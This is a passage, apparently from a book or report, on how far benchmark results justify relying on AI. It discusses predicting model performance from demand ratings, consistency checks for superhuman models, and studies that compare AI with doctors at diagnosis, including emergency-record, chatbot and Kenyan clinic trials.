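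*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for making such predictions. The method uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and 15 language models answered the questions.

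A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In one of Zhou and colleagues' illustrations, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. They would predict failure because the task's demand on the second scale exceeds the system's ability. Comparing the two scale by scale also shows why the system would fail, which an overall score can't show.

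For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a statistical program on each model's results and the questions' ratings, including one for how hard the answer was to guess. They then tested the program on questions it hadn't seen. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler program that used only a numerical summary of the words. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking:

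| New to the program | Demand ratings | Language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings worsened the least on unfamiliar material, while those based on the word summary were slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that people can partly predict how well a model's performance will carry over to new tasks. But an AUC of 0.75 means that, given one question a model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Its predicted success rates on new benchmarks were also off by about four percentage points on average, which is more than the importer's entire allowance for errors. The method could help the importer choose what to test, but the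 importer would still need to run the test.

The predictions were less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Leading models now mostly work like o1, so its figures are probably the better guide. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops largely to benchmarks that have too little variety and too few very hard questions. Researchers could fix both problems. The questions are also all text, and few involve anything like dealing with a supplier or a client.

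Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post about the study's publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the preprint, the AUCs for those two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and about 0.82 on new benchmarks. The 88% therefore looks like an AUC for familiar tasks, which would not mean that 88% of predictions about unfamiliar work are correct.

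### When people can't judge the answers

All these tests require a grader who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes what happens when nobody can. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred weren't always the ones that won games. If the AI is better than its graders, they may mark its best answers as mistakes.

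In chess, competition between engines shows which is stronger even if no human understands the moves. This works only where rules decide the winner. Two AIs can write competing tax advice, but neither wins until the tax authority or a court has ruled. Winning also doesn't prove that every move was good, as the hidden weakness in the Go program KataGo showed.

Forecasts of sales or elections can give an AI a track record because they can eventually be checked against what happened. But building a track record takes time, and success at predicting next month's sales is weak evidence about a forecast for 2050. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, also discuss predictions that affect their own outcomes. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail and customers rush to withdraw their money, the bank's collapse doesn't show that it was already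 in trouble.

Computer-checked proofs, such as those in Lean, give the strongest guarantee, but only for the statement proved. An engineer could prove that a bridge will stand according to certain equations, and the bridge could still fall because the equations leave out wind.

A tester can check an AI's answers for consistency without knowing the right answers. The tester asks questions whose right answers must be related in a particular way, and looks for answers that break the relation. For example, an AI that gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If its forecast for the group stage is 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

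The importer could reword 1,000 invoices without changing the goods they describe. If the AI gives 80 of them a different code after the rewording, at least one of the two codes for each is wrong. That makes at least 80 mistakes in 2,000 answers, or 4%, which is over the AI's 3% limit. The importer could find this out without knowing any of the correct codes.

Fluri and colleagues first tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They rotated and reflected 200,000 positions without pawns, which shouldn't change who is winning. Leela's ratings of the original and transformed positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended. Stronger versions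 were more consistent, but a program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to make forecasts. Both models are long out of date, but the checks would work on any model. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
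|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule figures look worse than they are. The check uses two methods to calculate the chance that both events happen, then compares the results. Because the researchers took the square root of the gap, a gap of just over four percentage points counted as a strong inconsistency, compared with 20 points in the check on an event and its opposite.

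Fixing one kind of inconsistency may not fix the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations after rewording rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, though that increase could be chance. A developer might therefore train an AI to pass the known checks without making it much more consistent in general.

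Legal decisions are another area where people often disagree about the right answer. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail based on the original record but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse. This shows a problem with the model's decisions even if we don't know which suspects deserved bail.

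An AI can pass consistency checks and still be wrong every time. A program that answers "50%" to every question about the future passes the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, but its forecasts are useless. An AI that learned last year's tariff could give every lamp the same wrong code, no matter how the importer words the invoice.

### The objection that nobody tests people this hard

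An AI company could reasonably object that its product is held to a higher standard than human brokers, who don't have to classify 2,300 shipments blind before starting work once they are licensed.

People do face other tests, though. As the bar exam example showed, we can also infer more from a person's exam result than from an AI's. Trainees usually work under supervision before they work alone, much like an AI in the first stage of a trial. Brokers may lose clients or their licence if they keep making mistakes, so they have good reason to ask when unsure. Human mistakes are also familiar. Tired people skip lines and mix up similar names, and offices have procedures to catch such errors.

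An AI starts without most of this support. Its mistakes can also spread further, because a hundred importers who use the same model may all get the same product wrong on the same day, whereas different brokers will make different mistakes.

An AI company can make up for some of the missing evidence by accepting liability for mistakes. If the seller agreed to pay $400 of every $500 loss, a wrong code would cost the importer $100, or $95 after the saved fee. Under the simple formula, the threshold would fall from 0.99 to 95/100, or 0.95. The offer would also be evidence that the AI is reliable, since a seller who expected many mistakes would lose money on it. Accepting liability works less well when the harm falls on other people, as it could with a wrong prescription.

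The objection is strongest in fields where human experts have a poor record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political experts' forecasts over about two decades, and on average they were less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In such fields, a title or a long career is weak evidence of accuracy, and an AI could be useful without being very accurate. An employer that never measures its experts' mistakes may also set the standard for AI too high. The importer's limit was 1% when it treated the broker as infallible and 3% when it counted the broker's mistakes, so an AI with a 2% error rate would pass only if those mistakes were counted.

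Experts should be tested more, rather than the AI less. An AI is also much easier to test. At ten minutes a shipment, a broker would need almost ten weeks of full-time work to get through 2,300 shipments, while an AI could probably do it in a day. The importer can also show an AI the same shipment in ten different wordings, whereas a broker would soon recognise it.

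## AI and doctors at diagnosis, worked through

Researchers have compared AI with doctors on written puzzles and real patients' records, and have tested it in clinics. The AI looks best on the puzzles and least impressive in the clinics, so diagnosis is a good field for examining how much a high score should count when deciding whether to rely on an AI.

The best-known recent claim comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, who published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* in *Science* on 30 April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1 and an early version of it, o1-preview, and concluded that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

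### Published cases

The largest experiment used 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These are difficult cases that the journal publishes together with the diagnosis, and researchers have long used them to test diagnostic programs. For each one, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%. An earlier study had scored physicians on 101 of these cases, and the model scored higher than they did.

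The model might have seen some of the answers during training. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared its scores on cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% on the newer ones (25 of 34), which isn't a statistically significant difference. But with so few newer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +23 points, so the check could have missed a fairly large boost from having seen the answers.

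Other experiments used fewer cases and took the physicians' scores from earlier studies:

| What the test measured | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores for written reasoning | 20, each in four stages | 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Median score for choosing treatment and next steps | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Median score for diagnosis with reasons | 6 | 97% | 74% |
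| Median share of dangerous conditions listed at the start | 18 | 92% | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract reports that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment, which is slightly stronger than these results support. On diagnosis with reasons, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, but the interval just included zero. On dangerous conditions that a doctor must not overlook, the model had no clear lead over doctors or even over the older GPT-4.

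The abstract also mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of them come from another experiment, in which 553 practitioners estimated the probability of disease in five cases. A group that large gives a precise average for those five cases, but five cases are weak evidence of how doctors would perform on the thousands of others they might see.

The lead on treatment decisions is the hardest to interpret. The physicians' scores come from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 doctors answered the same five cases in 2023 and 2024. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians grade the model's new answers, then compared the results with the old scores. In the critical letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap can't be cleanly attributed to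 the model being better than physicians. That seems right, because a model that writes at length can pick up marks for steps a busy doctor would consider too obvious to write down. Still, GPT-4 also writes at length and scored only 42%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Emergency patients in Boston

The emergency experiment is the most convincing part of the study because it used real patients' records. The researchers took the text of records for 76 randomly chosen patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), when an emergency doctor saw them, and when the hospital admitted them to a ward or intensive care.

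At each point, o1 and two experienced physicians read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5 without being told who had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. The shares of lists that reached this standard were:

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
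| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than Physician 1 and 13 more than Physician 2. If we treat the patients as independent samples, the interval for its lead over Physician 1 runs from about −4 to +27 points. A patient-by-patient comparison would probably narrow this interval, as in the OSWorld example.

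The blinding worked well, though not perfectly. One grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists. The other did so for 83.6% and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about 93% of this grader's guesses were right. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their disagreements.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the two physicians were internists, specialists in general adult medicine. Two of the three comparisons concern the emergency department, and emergency doctors might have done better at triage. With only two physicians in the baseline, the result also depends heavily on which doctors were chosen. At admission, Physician 1 was 9 points ahead of Physician 2, while o1 was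 less than 3 points ahead of Physician 1.

The experiment supports the claim that o1, working from the written records of 76 patients whom one Boston hospital later admitted, listed the right diagnosis or a very close one more often than either of two internists. Its advantage was statistically significant at triage and at the emergency doctor's evaluation.

### What the comparison left out

Neither o1 nor the two internists met the patients. Nurses and doctors had already asked the questions, examined the patients and decided what to write down. According to the preprint, the triage notes included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The comparison was fair in that o1 and the internists had the same notes, but o1's score depended partly on other doctors' work.

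The model also read reports of scans instead of looking at the scans. Nobody used its lists to choose a treatment, so the experiment can't show whether any patient would have recovered sooner or avoided harm. The sample excluded patients the emergency department sent home, and deciding who can safely go home is a large part of an emergency doctor's job.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency decisions are often more about where a patient should go and what to do immediately than about the exact diagnosis. They studied only six aspects of clinical reasoning, all in internal and emergency medicine, and didn't test doctors working with o1. They also warn that AI may do better on cases clinicians have tidied up for teaching than on messy records. They call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the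 time a clinic starts using the AI.

The *Science* paper is also worded more cautiously than the preprint, which had "superhuman" in its title and claimed superhuman performance on general diagnostic and management reasoning. The *Science* paper dropped the word from its title and conclusions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, however, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticises a press release for announcing that the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", when its task was to give second opinions on diagnosis. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the researchers didn't analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. An average of 67% would be less reassuring if the errors were concentrated among elderly patients, for example.

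In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, interprets the study similarly. He thinks it shows that the models' diagnostic skill is real and not a product of artificial test cases, but not that using a model improves care. He also considers models poor at gathering information from many sources, which doctors do by examining a patient or phoning a relative, for example.

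### Why another study found an 80% failure rate

Two weeks before the *Science* paper came out, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported much less favorable results in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual. The models received each case in stages and had to list possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

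In the *Science* study's main diagnostic tests, a list passed if it included the patient's actual disease or something very close. Rao and colleagues passed a list only if it included every diagnosis the manual considered reasonable and no others. A model that listed five of the manual's six reasonable diagnoses, including the patient's actual disease, would pass by the first standard and fail by the second.

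All-or-nothing scoring can produce a high failure rate from fairly good answers. If a question has eight options, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, its chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. It would fail 83% of such questions. (This assumes that mistakes on different options are independent.)

The study's own summary score suggests that the models did better on differentials than the failure rate implies. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas as a five-sided shape and compared its area with that of a perfect score. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the shape, the score is

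score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with 20% accuracy on differentials and 100% on everything else would score (3 + 2 × 0.2)/5, or 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, so its accuracy on differentials must have been at least 45% by this measure, which apparently gives partial credit.

Model choice explains less of the gap. Rao and colleagues included old, weak models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores. Models built for reasoning did better overall. But the 21 models also included o1 and newer systems such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and differential diagnosis was still the weakest area. So the difference in scoring is probably the main reason the two studies' results look so different.

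A list that contains the right diagnosis could still lead to harm if it omits a dangerous alternative, because doctors use a differential to decide what to test for and what to rule out. The closest measure of this in the *Science* study is the share of dangerous conditions listed, and the model had no significant lead on it. Rao and colleagues think models settle on one answer too early, but the failure rate they report can't establish this by itself, because a model also fails when its list is too long.

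Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their study to compare models with people. No doctors took the test, so the results don't show that AI is worse than doctors. Doctors might also fail most of these questions under all-or-nothing scoring.

### When the public asks a chatbot

Both studies gave the models well-organised medical information, but members of the public have to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with colleagues in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*.

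Researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% in the control group. They chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

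So the models' ability to identify the conditions mostly didn't carry over to conversations with users. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a chatbot made it. A hospital that looked only at the 94.9% would have wrongly expected the chatbots to help. But the participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The models are also old, and a chatbot that asks better questions could close part of the gap.

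Medical training may help people to use a model's answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But qualified doctors don't always benefit as much. In earlier research, the median scores on the six cases requiring a diagnosis with reasons were 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors using it and 74% for doctors without it.

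On the five treatment cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%), while doctors without it scored 34%. In the Science Media Centre comments, Xing says this suggests that doctors may defer to AI without realising it. The diagnostic cases suggest otherwise, because doctors who deferred to GPT-4 on them would have scored much higher than 76%. Neither the model's score nor the doctor's reliably predicts how well the two will do together.

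### AI that talks to patients

An AI that replaced the first conversation with a doctor would have to collect the information itself. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test built on simulated psychiatric interviews, medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 points on objective measures of competence, and experts beat it by 37. But graders rated the best models above the experts for expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. The experts were better at running the interview. A claim that either side is better overall would hide most of these differences.

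*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 90% of them, and had put it among its first three suggestions for 75%.

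Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The study was too small to show that the two were equally good. Their opinions also weren't independent, because the clinicians received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the clinicians' diagnoses, and perhaps the final diagnosis in the record. The clinicians could also examine patients or question them further.

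A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a stop show only that the rate of such stops is likely to be below about 3%. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone with more than one main complaint. AMIE did well with real patients, which is evidence that its performance with simulated patients carries over, but only to a fairly simple group under close supervision.

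### Errors and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

The largest tests in routine care come from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and aren't physicians.

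An earlier version of the tool had mixed results. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The AI gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits (8.0%), the clinicians' first notes contained a risk that was fully removed by the end. A clinician who could tell good advice from bad would have gained a lot from the tool, but the clinicians failed to catch many of the harmful suggestions.

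Penda then redesigned the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

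The tool may reduce errors in the notes more than it reduces mistakes in care, because it also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A doctor who asked about a fever but forgot to record the answer would look worse than one the tool reminded to record it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, provide stronger evidence. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients, and followed them for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing more advanced care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

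Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failure rates differed between clinics, the raw percentages would partly reflect where patients were treated.

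Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.8% would require about 73,000 patients per group by the earlier sample-size formula, even before accounting for each clinician treating many patients. So the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest benefit or a slight harm.

The tool did improve other things. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. Patients' antibiotics cost about 15 cents less on average, while the AI cost about 4 cents per patient. But it may be hard to turn better decisions into better outcomes in primary care, because many patients recover even when their care isn't ideal. Judging by Korom and colleagues' figures, reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the AI,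 yet treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the trial.

Clinicians also ignored some good advice. The experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195 of them. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in 28% of cases. A clinic that used newer models or persuaded staff to pay more attention to good alerts might get better results, but they might be worse if staff also started following bad alerts.

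These trials test whether AI helps clinicians, so even a large benefit wouldn't show that the AI was better than a doctor. Evidence about patient outcomes is also scarce across the field. Only five of the 11 studies in the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported them. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) also describes the effects on patients as uncertain.

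### The six links in medicine

The table applies the six links between a score and reliance to the claim that AI is better than doctors at diagnosis.

| Link | Evidence in medicine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI scored higher than the human baseline | o1 beat two internists on 76 patients' records, and o1-preview led on most written tests | More patients, and many more doctors reading the same records |
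| The comparison was fair | The emergency comparison used the same text for everyone and largely successful blinding | Emergency doctors in the baseline, and doctors who can examine the patient |
| The gain is in quality, not only speed or cost | Graders scored diagnoses, not speed. In the Kenyan trial, notes improved while the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups | Evidence on whether longer lists of diagnoses lead to unnecessary tests |
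| The score reflects the capability named | Models often name the right disease, but Rao and colleagues found much weaker results when the list had to be complete | Doctors' scores on the same complete-list test, and more evidence on dangerous conditions |
| The capability carries over | AMIE listed the final diagnosis for 90 of 100 real patients, but members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them | Results from other hospitals and specialties, and from patients whom emergency departments send home |
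| People may rely on the AI's judgement | Agweyu and colleagues found no significant reduction in treatment failure when clinicians used AI and kept the final decision | Randomised trials in which clinicians act on the AI's diagnosis without redoing the work, with enough patients to detect rare harms |
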